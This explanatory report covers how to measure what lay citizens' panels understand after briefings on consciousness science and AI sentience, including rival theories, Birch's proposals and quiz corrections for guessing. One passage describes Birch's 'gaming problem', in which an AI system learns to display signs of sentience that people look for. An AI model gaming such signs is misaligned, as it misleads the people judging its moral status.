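# Measuring what lay panels understand after briefings on consciousness science and AI

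## What would a panel on AI sentience be asked, and why does its understanding matter?

Governments and researchers sometimes put a difficult question to a panel of ordinary people, chosen to resemble the wider public, who hear from experts, discuss the question and then give a view. Panels have considered abortion in Ireland, nuclear reactors in South Korea and city finances in Melbourne. Some philosophers and AI researchers now want the public to deliberate about AI that might be able to feel, and about what protection, if any, it should get. A panel on this question would first need a briefing (reading material, talks and sessions for questioning experts) on consciousness science, whose researchers disagree about the basics. The value of its verdict, the final recommendation or vote, would depend on how much of the briefing the panel understood.

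### How panels work

Organisers use many names for panels, and one name often covers quite different events. In *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a chapter for the OECD (an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies), Česnulaitytė sorted 289 exercises by design rather than name. Three of the resulting formats matter for AI sentience.

| Format | Average size | Average meeting time | First to last meeting | Result |
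|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative poll | 226 people | 1.6 days | one event | opinions before and after |
| Citizens' jury | 34 people | 4.1 days | 5 weeks | joint recommendations |
| Citizens' assembly | 90 people | 18.8 days | 47 weeks | detailed joint recommendations |

Recruitment usually involves a lottery. In the version that Canadian and Australian organisers developed, organisers send 10,000 to 20,000 letters to random addresses, then draw again from those who accept to form a group that matches the population on basic demographic traits. The match is never perfect because people can decline. As the philosopher Jonathan Birch told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, people who never vote are also unlikely to turn up for a panel.

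In a deliberative poll, a format that James Fishkin devised in 1988, the members first answer a questionnaire. According to *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, the organisers then send them balanced briefing materials and invite them to spend a weekend together. In small groups with trained moderators, the members work out questions, which competing experts and politicians answer in front of everyone. At the end, the members answer the original questionnaire again. *The Academic debate*, by Fishkin and Luskin, describes a further questionnaire on arrival, which helps to separate what members learned at home from what they learned at the event. The members do not agree on a joint text, so the result is the percentage giving each answer before and after.

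The members of a citizens' jury question witnesses, deliberate and draft recommendations together. In the original format, which Ned Crosby designed in the United States in 1971, 12 to 24 people meet for three to six days in a row. Canadian and Australian juries tend to be larger, around 36 to 45 people, and their organisers spread the meetings over several weekends because they think the gaps help people learn.

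Citizens' assemblies go through the same phases at greater length. An advisory group of researchers often assembles the evidence beforehand, and assembly members can ask for more experts if they feel something is missing. After facilitated discussion, members decide, usually by majority vote, and a minority report may record the dissent. The authority that commissioned the assembly then responds. Governments have acted on some verdicts. The Irish government called a referendum on abortion after its assembly reported, and the South Korean government resumed building two reactors after a deliberative poll of 471 participants recommended it.

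### Consciousness, sentience and the rival theories

A being is conscious if it has any subjective experience. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, use the phrasing philosophers favour when they ask whether there is anything it is like to be ChatGPT. Sentience is narrower. Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, defines it as the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. A machine that had visual experiences but no pains, pleasures or moods would be conscious but not sentient.

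Asking a panel about consciousness rather than sentience would change what it was deciding. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, argues in a forthcoming chapter that consciousness is enough for moral standing even where nothing feels good or bad, and David Papineau argues in the same volume that consciousness is too loose a concept to settle who matters. (Both summaries come from the June 2026 *Digital Minds Newsletter*, by Will, Mitch and colleagues.) If Chalmers is right, a panel that considered only suffering would overlook some machines that matter morally. Birch also warns against confusing sentience with intelligence, because an AI can have one without the other. A computer emulation of an animal's brain might feel pain without doing anything impressive, and a very capable program might feel nothing.

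Experts disagree about whether machines will ever be conscious. Eric Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, of whom 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% by 2100. Their disagreement reflects competing theories of what consciousness is.

Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once, such as those for memory, speech and planning. The theory doesn't require neurons, so a program on an ordinary computer could be conscious if its parts shared information in the right way. Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious when the mind also represents itself as being in that state, so consciously seeing red requires both registering red and monitoring that registration. Most versions would also allow software to be conscious, though a chatbot's fluent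 writing about its own states doesn't show that it monitors any. Integrated information theory equates consciousness with the degree to which a physical system's parts act on one another as a unified whole, beyond what they do separately. Its defenders look at the hardware, not the program, and conclude that conventional chips have almost no consciousness whatever software they run, while a machine with different wiring might have some. Biological views tie consciousness to features of living bodies, such as metabolism or an organism's constant work of keeping itself alive. They tend to rule out consciousness in AI on today's computers, but some allow for it in artificial systems that resemble living things much more closely.

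The same chatbot on the same chips could therefore be conscious under one theory but not under another. No theory has enough support to settle the question. Birch told 80,000 Hours that he gives none of them more than a 50% chance of being correct. Schwitzgebel lists Anil Seth, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Ned Block among the prominent thinkers who stress biology, but Christian de Weerd, in a report summarised by Will and colleagues, calls the biological approach underdeveloped as a research programme. In a later paper, *AI Consciousness*, Birch says the theoretical understanding of consciousness is too immature for confident answers in either direction.

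### Who wants the public involved, and for what

Birch's book contains the most detailed proposal. He worries about what he calls the tyranny of expert values. Thomas Metzinger, another philosopher, has called for a moratorium on research that knowingly risks creating artificial sentience. A moratorium might prevent large-scale suffering, but it might also prevent large economic gains that would make human lives easier. The two can't be compared in a common unit, so an expert who recommends for or against the moratorium has already weighted them by personal values, perhaps without noticing. Birch thinks that in a democracy, citizens should do this weighting.

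He wants panels of at least 150 people, a compromise between the 1,000 or more that pollsters like and the 10 to 25 that works best for discussion. The members would hear evidence together, split into small groups to question experts and deliberate, and come back together to vote. Experts would judge whether a machine's sentience is a realistic possibility, and the panel would vote only on which precautions are proportionate to the risk.

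Birch breaks "proportionate" into four tests so that people can discuss it. The first is whether the measure could be ethically acceptable at all. The second is whether it is adequate, meaning that it reduces the risk to a tolerable level or, failing that, does as well as any permissible option can. The third is whether it is reasonably necessary or heavier than it has to be, and the fourth is whether it is consistent with how society treats comparable risks. One measure to test is Birch's own suggestion that companies whose work creates even a small risk of sentient AI should need a licence and have to sign up to a code of practice.

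A panel needs specific options to choose from. Birch points to the Climate Assembly UK, where 99% of members endorsed forests and better forest management. Every major party supported forests at the time, with plans ranging from 30 million to 100 million new trees a year, and the vote didn't favour any plan over the others. A panel that endorsed "taking AI welfare seriously" would give ministers similarly little guidance. Birch wants elected representatives to be free to implement, amend or overturn what a panel recommends, and he suspects that welfare protection for AI in particular may eventually need a referendum.

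In *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement*, Bales and Gabriel (2026) expect some people to grow attached to AI systems and regard them as conscious, while others find the idea absurd. Science may not reconcile them. Bales and Gabriel's main proposal for handling this disagreement is continuing public deliberation, through which people might find policies they can all accept for different reasons, or compromises that give every side something. They concede that deliberation is slow and hard to sustain. They also envisage it taking place across society, so a single panel could be at most one part of it.

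*AI Consciousness Will Divide Society* uses recent data to argue that experts and the public are both already divided and should not be expected to converge. Will and colleagues recount that in 2026 Pope Leo XIV wrote in an encyclical that AI systems do not feel joy or pain, and that Richard Dawkins announced, after three days of conversation with Anthropic's Claude, that it was conscious. Policy is also changing. Hoel and Aguirre count at least four US states that explicitly prohibit legal personhood for AI, and Anthropic has banned abusive behaviour towards its models.

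That ban is one of the things that prompted Naaman and Pasquale (2026) to argue, in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, that tests alone cannot settle the matter. They write that somebody still has to interpret any test's result as consciousness or as something else, and that this interpretation involves values as well as facts. Their own values lead them to reject AI consciousness outright, and they want society to deliberately choose to do the same to protect human rights.

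Birch starts from much the same uncertainty as Naaman and Pasquale but arrives at precautions, so their conclusion does not follow from the limits of testing. They reach it because they expect rights for AI to harm people, for instance when machines that can write without limit drown out human speech. A rule against cruelty to chatbots would not give any chatbot free speech, but they think recognising AI as conscious would lead from such protections to such rights. The question Birch would put to a panel is very close to asking how likely this is, and whether the risk of it outweighs the risk of ignoring real suffering. Other people with the same information might answer differently from Naaman and Pasquale.

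### Has such a panel met?

Searches up to December 2026 found no panel on AI sentience in any of the three formats, and therefore no measurements of what such a panel understood. A panel may have met without leaving a public record. The lack of panels is not very surprising, since *Digital minds governance*, an overview based on interviews with experts, describes its field as barely existing.

Panels on AI in general are easier to find. According to Connected by Data's *Involving the public in AI policymaking* (2024), the People's Panel on AI spent four days in London in 2023 listening to expert witnesses and attending public sessions, then made seven recommendations. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out 20 proposals that 40 people in French-speaking Switzerland produced in November 2025, along with a survey of 734 residents. Companies including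 Meta and Microsoft have joined Stanford in an Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes the forum as the first of its kind, and CIP's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* lists the partners.

The closest case with any measurement of knowledge is the Meta Community Forum of October 2024, also on AI agents. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that about 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey read background material, discussed 19 proposals and questioned experts. A control group of about 1,000 similar people answered the same surveys without deliberating. Participants understood some facts about AI better afterward, but still found more technical points difficult, such as hallucination,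 the tendency of AI systems to produce false or nonsensical output.

That is a warning for anyone planning a panel on sentience. Hallucination is a fairly concrete idea, and most of those participants had used AI before they arrived. People have no similar everyday experience to help them understand integrated information theory.

### Why the vote is not enough

Panelists should be tested on their understanding, even though voters are not, because the case for listening to a panel depends on it. A panel of 150 people has no mandate from the millions who did not take part. Birch argues for listening to it because its decision approximates what the whole society would have decided if everyone had received the relevant information and had time to deliberate. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab defends deliberative polls in nearly the same words. Both defences assume that panelists understood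 the information. If they did not, the panel provides no more than a small opinion poll would, at much greater expense.

A vote alone cannot show that a panel understood its briefing. At a deliberative poll in London in January 2010, support for full disclosure of lobbyists' contacts with members of parliament and civil servants fell from 89% to 59%, one of the largest shifts that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab reports from its events. These percentages are consistent with several explanations. Participants may have learned of a drawback they had not considered, a persuasive speaker or a one-sided page in the briefing may have swayed them, or some may have misread what the proposal would do.

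With AI sentience the same ambiguity would be worse. If 100 of 150 panelists voted for Birch's licensing scheme, some might have understood that the theories conflict and decided that even a modest chance of mass suffering justifies licensing. Others might have heard three talks by researchers sympathetic to machine consciousness and one by a sceptic, and assumed that scientific opinion was split in the same ratio. Still others might believe that a chatbot saying it is in pain is good evidence that it is. This is a serious mistake, because chatbots learn from enormous amounts of human writing and can reproduce the way people talk about pain whether or not they feel any. Birch calls a broader version of this the gaming problem: once a system or its designer has learned what people treat as a sign of sentience, the sign stops being reliable. Confusion can produce "no" votes just as easily.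 A panelist who thinks "it is only code" settles the question has taken one side of the scientific dispute, possibly without knowing that there is another.

A slanted briefing is the hardest of these to detect from outside, because a panel that has absorbed a one-sided account will still sound well informed. Birch told 80,000 Hours that he once feared panels were "expertise laundering", in which experts state their views and have them returned as the will of the people. His experience with a panel on the genome editing of farm animals reassured him, but that is one panel, on another subject, as seen by one of its experts. To find out what a verdict on AI sentience is based on, organisers would need panelists to show what they understand, rather than just report how well they feel they understand it.

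## How much does a panelist need to understand?

Organisers have to decide how much panelists need to understand before anyone can test whether they understood enough of a briefing. The amount depends on how organisers divide a decision about AI between the experts and the panel. If experts settle all the scientific questions, panelists could manage with very little knowledge of consciousness science. If panelists have to judge how seriously to take a machine's possible suffering, they need to know what the experts disagree about. On the most demanding view, they need to weigh the arguments themselves.

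### Leaving the science to experts

Birch asks the least of panelists. In his scheme, a group of experts first decides whether a system is a "sentience candidate". A system qualifies only if there is evidence of a realistic possibility of sentience that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore, and the evidence is rich enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare and design precautions. The citizens' panel takes the experts' finding as given and uses his four tests to debate which precautions are proportionate.

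Each test has factual questions for the experts and a question of values for the panel. One example is the proposal to license companies whose work might create sentient AI. For permissibility in principle, lawyers would say which rights a licence restricts and rule out any option that violates an absolute right, such as freedom from slavery. Panelists would then decide whether a lawful option still departs too far from shared values. For adequacy, scientists would estimate how far licensing reduces the risk, and panelists would decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. Birch refuses to set a general threshold, such as a 10% chance of harm, because he thinks any figure would be arbitrary. For reasonable necessity, experts would compare the burdens of licensing with those of other adequate options, and the panel would decide whether it could justify those burdens to the people who bear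 them. For consistency, experts would describe how society manages comparable risks and what new risks a licence might create. If licensing broke with past practice, the panel would decide whether the break was justified.

Birch imagines each test taking about a day. Experts would begin with presentations and stay to answer questions, but would not share their own views on the value questions. They would say how confident they were and use standard phrases for probabilities, so that "unlikely" meant the same thing from every speaker. Panelists would need to understand that risk comes in degrees and that precautions can lower it by degrees. This is about the level of understanding needed to fill in a risk assessment form. Birch accepts that some panelists may need a little training in this, but he doesn't expect them to learn detailed science or mathematics.

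Birch even sees an advantage in panelists who lack specialist knowledge. Most of the people burdened by a precaution will lack it too, and the precaution can't be justified to them with reasons they can't follow. Panelists also know about their own experiences and priorities. Birch quotes W. E. B. Du Bois, the American sociologist and civil rights campaigner, who wrote that "only the sufferer knows his sufferings".

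That argument is weaker for AI than for other cases in Birch's book. He opens with Kate Bainbridge, whose doctors presumed she was unconscious during about five months of unresponsiveness. She later used a keyboard to describe how frightening and painful her treatment had been. A panel on unresponsive patients could hear from someone like Bainbridge, but a chatbot's description of its own suffering would not be reliable testimony for a panel on AI. Experts would lack reliable testimony too, so this is no reason to prefer them to citizens, but it does mean that panelists can learn less than usual from their own experience.

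In *Discriminating Citizens*, Robert Evans and Alex Plows of Cardiff University similarly divide a decision into a technical phase, which aims at reliable knowledge and calls for people with relevant expertise, and a political phase, in which citizens without that expertise have a proper role. They also point out that people can judge scientific claims without much technical understanding, by noticing inconsistencies or asking who stands to gain. People living around the Sellafield nuclear site in England, for example, were sceptical of official assurances about radioactivity because accidents and alarms were part of their everyday lives. A panelist could likewise ask whether a company that sells chatbots has a motive to deny that its chatbots suffer.

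### Why Birch changed his mind about panels

Birch once doubted that lay panels could work. He wondered whether people without scientific training would grasp the fundamental issues, and whether organisers would end up asking them to settle scientific disputes far outside their knowledge. In 2021 and 2022 he answered questions at public dialogues on genome editing in farmed animals, run for the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British body that advises on the ethics of biological and medical research.

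Basis Social's *Online Public Dialogue on Genome Editing in Farmed Animals* (2021) describes a 2021 event in which 41 people met online on three weekday evenings. Contributors to the event included academics, the National Farmers Union, an animal welfare group and the campaign Beyond GM. An updated version of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Genome editing and farmed animal breeding* (2021) records a second dialogue, with 80 people, that ran from May to July 2022.

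Birch was impressed that participants deferred to experts on science while disagreeing with them on many questions of value. Participants saw that disease resistance, which supporters of genome editing often cite as a benefit to animals, might also let farmers crowd animals more closely. The council's expert report repeatedly called intensive farming "entrenched" and treated this as a reason to consider changing the animals rather than the farms. Birch thinks the public is better placed than experts to judge which practices society could give up.

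Basis Social recorded one exchange that supports his impression. Participants heard that genome editing is not wildly different from the selective breeding farmers already do. This did not reassure them, because they already saw selective breeding as part of an intensive system that often worked against animal welfare. They had to follow the comparison to answer it that way.

Still, Birch reports an impression, not test scores. The council commissioned the 2021 dialogue to let people frame the issues in their own terms, partly because it thought earlier discussion had focused too narrowly on technical questions of safety. Such a dialogue can show that people reason well about farming without showing whether they could follow a dispute in genetics. Participants could also take it for granted that pigs and chickens suffer, whereas experts disagree about whether AI systems can.

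### Knowing what the experts disagree about

Birch's division is not entirely clean, because whether a system is a sentience candidate depends partly on values. He admits that questions in this area "blend evaluative and scientific components, with no sharp dividing line". His definition of a sentience candidate contains the word "irresponsible", and people with different values will find different things irresponsible to ignore. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a critical review of his book, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) expect disputes over "realistic" and "rich enough" too. They quote Birch's concession that his line among insects is a judgement call, and that other expert panels could easily draw it elsewhere.

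Lakhany goes further in a commentary on the book, arguing that a standard neutral between all the theories would have to admit the view that every living thing is conscious. Plants and bacteria would then count as candidates, and the standard would guide nobody. A standard that relies only on scientific evidence would give guidance, but Lakhany thinks choosing it already means taking a side. Expert readers also disagree about what Birch's framework allows. Lakhany reads it as counting the all-life view among reasonable positions, while Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong read it as ruling that view out.

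For AI, Birch would look for signs that a system has taught itself to reproduce the features that certain theories, such as global workspace theory, treat as the basis of consciousness. A defender of integrated information theory would reply that software features are irrelevant. Birch can answer that a candidate needs only a realistic possibility of sentience, and that one credible theory may be enough to establish it. But then the label "candidate" doesn't show whether a single theory favours the system or nearly all of them do.

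Panelists need to understand how likely sentience is, because how much precaution is enough depends on it. A two-year ban on a product could look reasonable if the chance that the product suffers is one in three, and absurd if the chance is one in a million. Birch agrees that weak evidence cannot justify radical measures. When the evidence is weak, he wants experts to say so and the panel to take that into account.

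A single overall probability would not be enough either, because which precautions would work depends on which theory is right. Suppose a government forbade companies to build programs that broadcast information the way workspace theory describes. The rule would reduce the risk if that theory is right, but it would do almost nothing if integrated information theory is right, in which case restricting certain kinds of chip would work better. Birch leaves estimates of risk reduction to experts, but experts who hold different theories would give the panel different estimates. Panelists who didn't know why the estimates differed would have little basis for choosing between them except which speaker they liked.

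Panelists also need to notice when an expert presents a value judgment as fact. Birch's example is the closing of British schools in March 2020. Epidemiologists recommended it as part of "the only viable strategy at the current time", which sounds like a finding. In Birch's analysis, the advisers had also judged, without saying so, that the harm to children mattered less than the harm from running out of intensive care beds. A scientist who tells a panel that AI suffering is "too remote to act on" would also be presenting a value judgment as fact, since no experiment can show how remote suffering must be to justify not acting on it.

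Caution can lead scientists to different standards of evidence. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong note that a scientist who most fears believing a falsehood will wait for strong evidence, whereas one who most fears missing a truth will take weak evidence seriously. According to Oxford Political Review's *Zeynep Pamuk on Politics and Expertise* (2024), the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk would let members of scientific advisory committees publish minority opinions so that a unanimous recommendation doesn't give a false impression of consensus. A panel on AI sentience would benefit from the same practice, provided its members could understand the minority's objections.

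### Weighing the theories

Pamuk wants citizens to do more than listen to the dissent. Her Harvard dissertation, *Examining the Experts* (2017), rejects the idea that experts supply neutral facts and citizens supply values. It traces this division to the sociologist Max Weber and argues that it rests on an outdated picture of science as value-free. In Persuasion's *What Happens When the Scientists Disagree?*, Pamuk proposes a "science court" in which competing experts would argue for different sides of a policy question and face cross-examination in front of a jury of randomly selected citizens. The jurors would test what the experts' views imply against their own priorities and then recommend a policy. They would have to follow an attack on an expert's reasoning and judge whether the expert had answered it, but they would not have to declare one scientific theory correct.

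The case for asking this much is that panelists who can't weigh the theories have to take somebody's word for them. Robert Dahl, a political scientist, made "enlightened understanding" one of his five criteria for a democratic process, meaning that each citizen should have adequate and equal opportunities to discover and check, in the time available, which choice would best serve their interests. O'Flynn and Sood apply the criterion to panels in *What Would Dahl Say?*. They list what an informed judgement requires, including the relevant facts on all sides, the logic and evidence behind predictions that a policy will succeed, its effects on oneself and others, other people's preferences and their reasons, and what society gives up by choosing one policy over another. They call the list "dauntingly long" and conclude that a panel can only aspire to cover it.

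Dahl's criterion is less demanding than the list suggests. It concerns opportunities to learn, so a panel could meet it even if half the members ignored an excellent briefing. It also allows for deadlines. Dahl wrote about citizens' own interests, so anyone applying the criterion to AI has to extend it to the interests of machines, which may not have any.

Panelists would find it hard to weigh theories of consciousness even after an excellent briefing. Evans and Plows describe a range of expertise that starts with a few basic facts and a simple popular understanding. A determined reader can go on to read the specialist literature without help. Learning to talk about a field as its specialists do takes time among them, and panelists would have a few days at most. Even Birch, who has spent much longer, is not convinced by any one theory. A panelist who left a weekend briefing sure that one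 theory was right would probably have misunderstood it.

### People outside the panel

Birch discusses a problem he calls uncomprehending deference, in which society expects ordinary citizens to go along with a group's decisions without understanding or accepting its reasons. He takes the problem from the philosopher Cristina Lafont, who is concerned with everyone who was not on the panel rather than with panelists who rely on experts.

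Lafont (2017) argues in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* that a panel stops mirroring the public when it filters out uninformed opinions, although supporters say it does both. By the end, panelists have learned things and changed their minds, so they no longer think as the public does. People at home can't assume that they would have agreed with the majority had they attended, because the outvoted members heard the same evidence and reached the opposite conclusion. Better briefings would not remove this problem, because the more panelists learn, the less they resemble the people they represent.

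Lafont imagines a panel that becomes convinced of the need for a law making everyone vegan while most of the public remains opposed. Birch replies that much of her objection's force comes from using such a radical example. He thinks nearly everyone accepts that people should take proportionate steps to avoid causing suffering to sentience candidates. His panels would start from that principle and decide only which steps to take. Elected representatives would then have good reason to follow the panel unless its recommendation violated one of their core commitments. If a panel called for a moratorium on AI under a government elected to invest in AI, Birch would hold a referendum.

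This reply works better for crabs than for chatbots. Someone who thinks that no program could ever feel anything, as Naaman and Pasquale do, will reject the experts' finding that a chatbot is a candidate, and so won't share the starting point. Birch also gives politicians a reason to follow a panel, but gives outsiders no reason to think that it decided as they would have.

Lafont (2020) explains in a later essay, *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, that her complaint was never mainly about ignorance. She distinguishes knowing nothing about an issue from having no reason to expect that the people deciding it share one's values and aims, and she objects only to deference in the second case. Birch's word "uncomprehending" tends to obscure this distinction. By Lafont's standard, a panelist can rely on a neuroscientist to describe a brain scan, since the panelist would presumably describe it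 the same way after the same training. The panelist has no such reason to rely on the neuroscientist's view of how much risk is worth tolerating. Her distinction therefore supports teaching panelists to recognize where an expert's claims depend on the expert's values, but gives much less support to the demand that they weigh the theories.

It also matters whether panelists can explain their reasons afterwards. Lafont points out that somebody who learns only that a majority favours gene editing of human embryos can't tell what else to believe, because the majority might think the technique harmless or think that its benefits outweigh serious risks. Similarly, a panel might support licensing AI companies because it suspects that today's chatbots suffer, or because it sees licensing as an inexpensive precaution against later systems. A member of the public could accept one of those reasons and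 reject the other. Lafont is happy for panels to challenge majority opinion, as long as the result prompts the public to examine the arguments and doesn't close the debate.

### Four levels of comprehension

Comprehension here means what a panelist can show, and it comes in four levels. Imagine that a company runs a chatbot on ordinary chips.

Recall means stating what the briefing said, for instance that integrated information theory concerns a machine's hardware and not its program. Contrast means telling rival views apart, so a panelist at this level can explain why one scientist thinks the chatbot might be conscious and another rules it out, even though both agree about how it works.

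Application means using a view on a new case. Suppose the company moves the same program to chips with very different wiring. A workspace theorist would have no reason to change their answer, but an integrated information theorist might. A panelist who can work this out without hearing it in the briefing has understood what the theories claim.

At the Limits level, a panelist can say what the evidence leaves open. If researchers found that the chatbot broadcasts information as workspace theory requires, the panelist should be able to say that it still might not feel pain, because the theory could be wrong or because a conscious system could have no good or bad feelings. Someone who learned nothing from the briefing could also say "nobody really knows," so an answer counts at this level only if it identifies what is unknown and why.

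None of the levels measures whether a panelist reaches the right verdict. Vera-Espinoza and Esquivel-Marín expect citizens' panels to favour their own species and to weaken precautions even for animals that undoubtedly feel. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong also find it hard to imagine panels acting boldly against entrenched human interests. They may be right, but a panelist can understand every theory and still put humans first, so a test that marked that panelist down would be measuring values rather than understanding.

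The three standards require different things at each level.

| Level | If experts settle the science | If panelists must know the shape of the disagreement | If panelists must weigh the theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | The experts' finding and how confident they are | Also the main theories and how much support each has | Also the main evidence for and against each theory |
| Contrast | Differences between the policy options | Also why the theories disagree about the same machine | Also which objections damage which theory |
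| Application | Using the four tests on each option | Also which precautions would work if a given theory were true | Also what each theory implies for an unfamiliar machine |
| Limits | A candidate may turn out not to be sentient | Also that no theory is established, and what hangs on this | Also which new findings should shift one's view, and how far |

For AI sentience, the middle standard is the most defensible minimum. Birch's lighter standard would be enough if experts could give the panel an agreed estimate of the risk, but they currently can't. The heaviest standard would require panelists to do in a few weekends what researchers have not managed in decades, and Lafont's account of deference doesn't require it. Even Birch's standard includes applying four tests to unfamiliar policies and remembering that a candidate may feel nothing. So a quiz that covered only recall would not show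 that panelists had met any of the three standards, whatever the pass mark and however organisers answer the worry that testing excludes people.

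## How does a knowledge quiz measure what was learned?

Recall is easiest to measure in deliberative polls, because participants already answer the same questionnaire before and after the event. Organisers add a few factual questions and compare the shares of correct answers. *Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting*, by Cor and Sood, lists the questions from 23 polls held between 1994 and 2011. Each quiz had 5 to 15 questions, each with a fixed set of answers. A British poll in 1995 asked whether it was true or false that Switzerland was about to join the European Union. An Australian poll before the 1999 referendum on becoming a republic asked which of four existing offices the proposed president's role would most resemble.

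### Choosing the questions

The quiz writer must first decide what participants ought to know. In *Measuring Political Knowledge*, Delli Carpini and Keeter (1993) built a test of what Americans know about national politics. They argued that no formula could settle which facts to test, because the choice ultimately depends on values. They read textbooks, works on citizenship and several decades of surveys, then asked 111 political scientists which topics and facts an average citizen should know. Of the eight topics offered, a majority considered only the institutions and processes of government essential. Delli Carpini and Keeter tested 42 questions on 610 people and recommended a five-question index.

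Panel organisers have an advantage because they can draw the questions from the briefing. But if the briefing is slanted, a quiz drawn from it will have the same slant and fail to reveal it. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) had an advisory committee vet the briefing materials for its June 2026 forum on AI wearables such as smart glasses. A committee that includes people from rival camps could also vet the quiz and add questions on anything the briefing left out.

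General questions are a poor substitute for questions on the topic. Delli Carpini and Keeter found that people who knew about one aspect of national politics tended to know about the others, so a short quiz could replace a long one. They warned that this might not hold for narrow subjects such as the tax code. Consciousness science is at least as narrow, so a panelist who knows a lot about politics may know nothing about it.

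Quiz questions also need to be suitably difficult. If 90% of participants already know a fact, the share who know it can rise by ten points at most, however good the briefing is. Test designers call this a ceiling effect. A 1996 British poll, for example, asked whether Princess Anne was next in line to the throne, which most participants could presumably answer before they arrived. A question can also be hard only because it tests memory for a detail. A 2008 poll on housing in San Mateo County, California, asked participants to choose the average rent of a two-bedroom apartment the previous September from five figures. A participant could follow the whole debate about housing and still forget that number. Trying the quiz out on other people first helps organisers find both kinds of question. Delli Carpini and Keeter pass on the advice to start with one and a half to two times as many questions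 as the final quiz needs.

### Asking twice, and asking people who stayed at home

Suppose 40% of panelists answer a question correctly before the event and 70% afterwards. Some might have learned the answer from the news in the meantime. A control group, which answers both questionnaires without attending, shows how much would have changed anyway. If its share of correct answers rises from 40% to 45%, the event accounts for 25 points of the panel's 30-point gain. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* (October 2025) compared 202 participants from across the United States with a control group of 273. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) used the same design in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, for a poll on AI in decisions about refugees, welfare and parole.

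The comparison works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. People who spend a weekend discussing AI may be more curious than people who only fill in a survey, and they may read more about it at home even if both groups start with the same score.

Asking the same question before and after a briefing can also help panelists learn the answer. A panelist who couldn't answer it the first time may look it up or listen for it during the briefing. Comparing the panel with a control group removes the effect of looking up the answer, because the control group can do that too. The effect of listening for it remains, because the control group gets no briefing. Researchers can check whether the first quiz had an effect by asking a randomly chosen half of the panelists certain questions only at the end. If the other half do better on those questions, the first quiz helped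 them learn the answers.

### Separating knowledge from lucky guesses

Another problem with closed questions is that people who don't know the answer can guess it. *Guessing and Forgetting* (Cor and Sood, 2016) gives a way to estimate how many do. For example, 400 panelists might answer a question with four options before and after the event.

| | Wrong after | Right after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
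| Wrong before | 90 | 150 | 240 |
| Right before | 30 | 130 | 160 |
| Total | 120 | 280 | 400 |

The panel gave 160 correct answers (40%) before the event and 280 (70%) after it, a raw gain of 30 percentage points. This understates what the panel learned, because fewer people knew the answers before the event, so the first score included more lucky guesses than the second.

To correct for this, Cor and Sood assume that a person either knows the answer or doesn't, that those who know it always get it right, and that everyone else guesses and is right at some constant rate. They also assume that nobody forgets the answer between the two quizzes or becomes convinced of a wrong one. Under these assumptions, the panel contains people who knew the answer all along, people who learned it, and people who never knew it. The calculation takes four steps.

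1. Anyone who was wrong at the end never knew the answer, since both other groups would have got it right. There are 90 + 30 = 120 such people, and 30 of them had been right the first time, which must have been luck. The guessing rate is therefore 30/120 = 0.25.
2. Those 120 people are only the guessers who were unlucky the second time, or 75% of all who never knew. The full number is 120/0.75 = 160.
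3. Of the 150 people who went from wrong to right, some never knew and simply guessed better the second time. Their expected number is 160 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 30, which leaves 120 who really learned.
4. Those 120 are only the learners who guessed wrong at first. A quarter of learners would have guessed right at first, so the total number of learners is 120/0.75 = 160, or 40% of the panel.

The remaining 80 people knew the answer from the start. The calculation simplifies to dividing the raw gain by the share of guesses that are wrong, here 0.30/0.75 = 0.40.

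Correcting for guessing raises the estimate of how much the panel learned but lowers the estimate of how much it knew. At the start, 40% of panelists answered correctly but only 20% knew the answer. At the end, 70% answered correctly and 60% knew it, so 40% learned it in between, rather than the 30% that the raw scores suggest. The 60% matters more than the 40% in deciding how much weight a verdict deserves, because panelists vote with everything they know at the end, including what they knew before the briefing.

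The correction describes the panel as a whole and can't identify individuals. Of the 280 people who were right at the end, 40 were guessing, but the table doesn't show which ones.

An older correction skips the first step and assumes that people guess blindly, so a question with four options has a guessing rate of one in four. The two methods agree in this example because the numbers happen to produce that rate. On real quizzes the rate may be quite different. A European poll in 2007 asked participants to place Nicolas Sarkozy on a political scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right) and accepted any answer from 6 to 10, so a blind guess had a 5 in 11 chance of being counted as correct. People can also rule out silly options or fall for plausible wrong ones. Cor and Sood's method estimates the rate from the answers. Sood and Cor provide free software for both corrections in *Adjust Estimates of Learning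 for Guessing*, and Sood still maintains it.

### If people forget, or are sure of something false

The first step fails if panelists forget. Some of the 30 people who went from right to wrong may have known the answer and forgotten it, rather than guessed correctly the first time. In that case the true guessing rate is below 0.25, but the four counts alone can't show how far below. The counts are compatible with any net gain between 30 and 40 points, depending on how much people forgot. If nobody forgot, the gain was 40 points. If nobody ever guessed correctly, 150 people learned the answer and 30 forgot it, for a net gain of 120 people, or 30 points.

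Cor and Sood call it a mild assumption that people do not lose knowledge over short periods. That is reasonable for a deliberative poll that lasts a weekend, but much less so for a citizens' assembly, which can run for most of a year. A third quiz partway through would make the guessing rate easier to estimate, because someone who knows nothing will rarely guess right three times in a row (about one time in 64 with four options). Researchers would still have to assume that nobody forgets.

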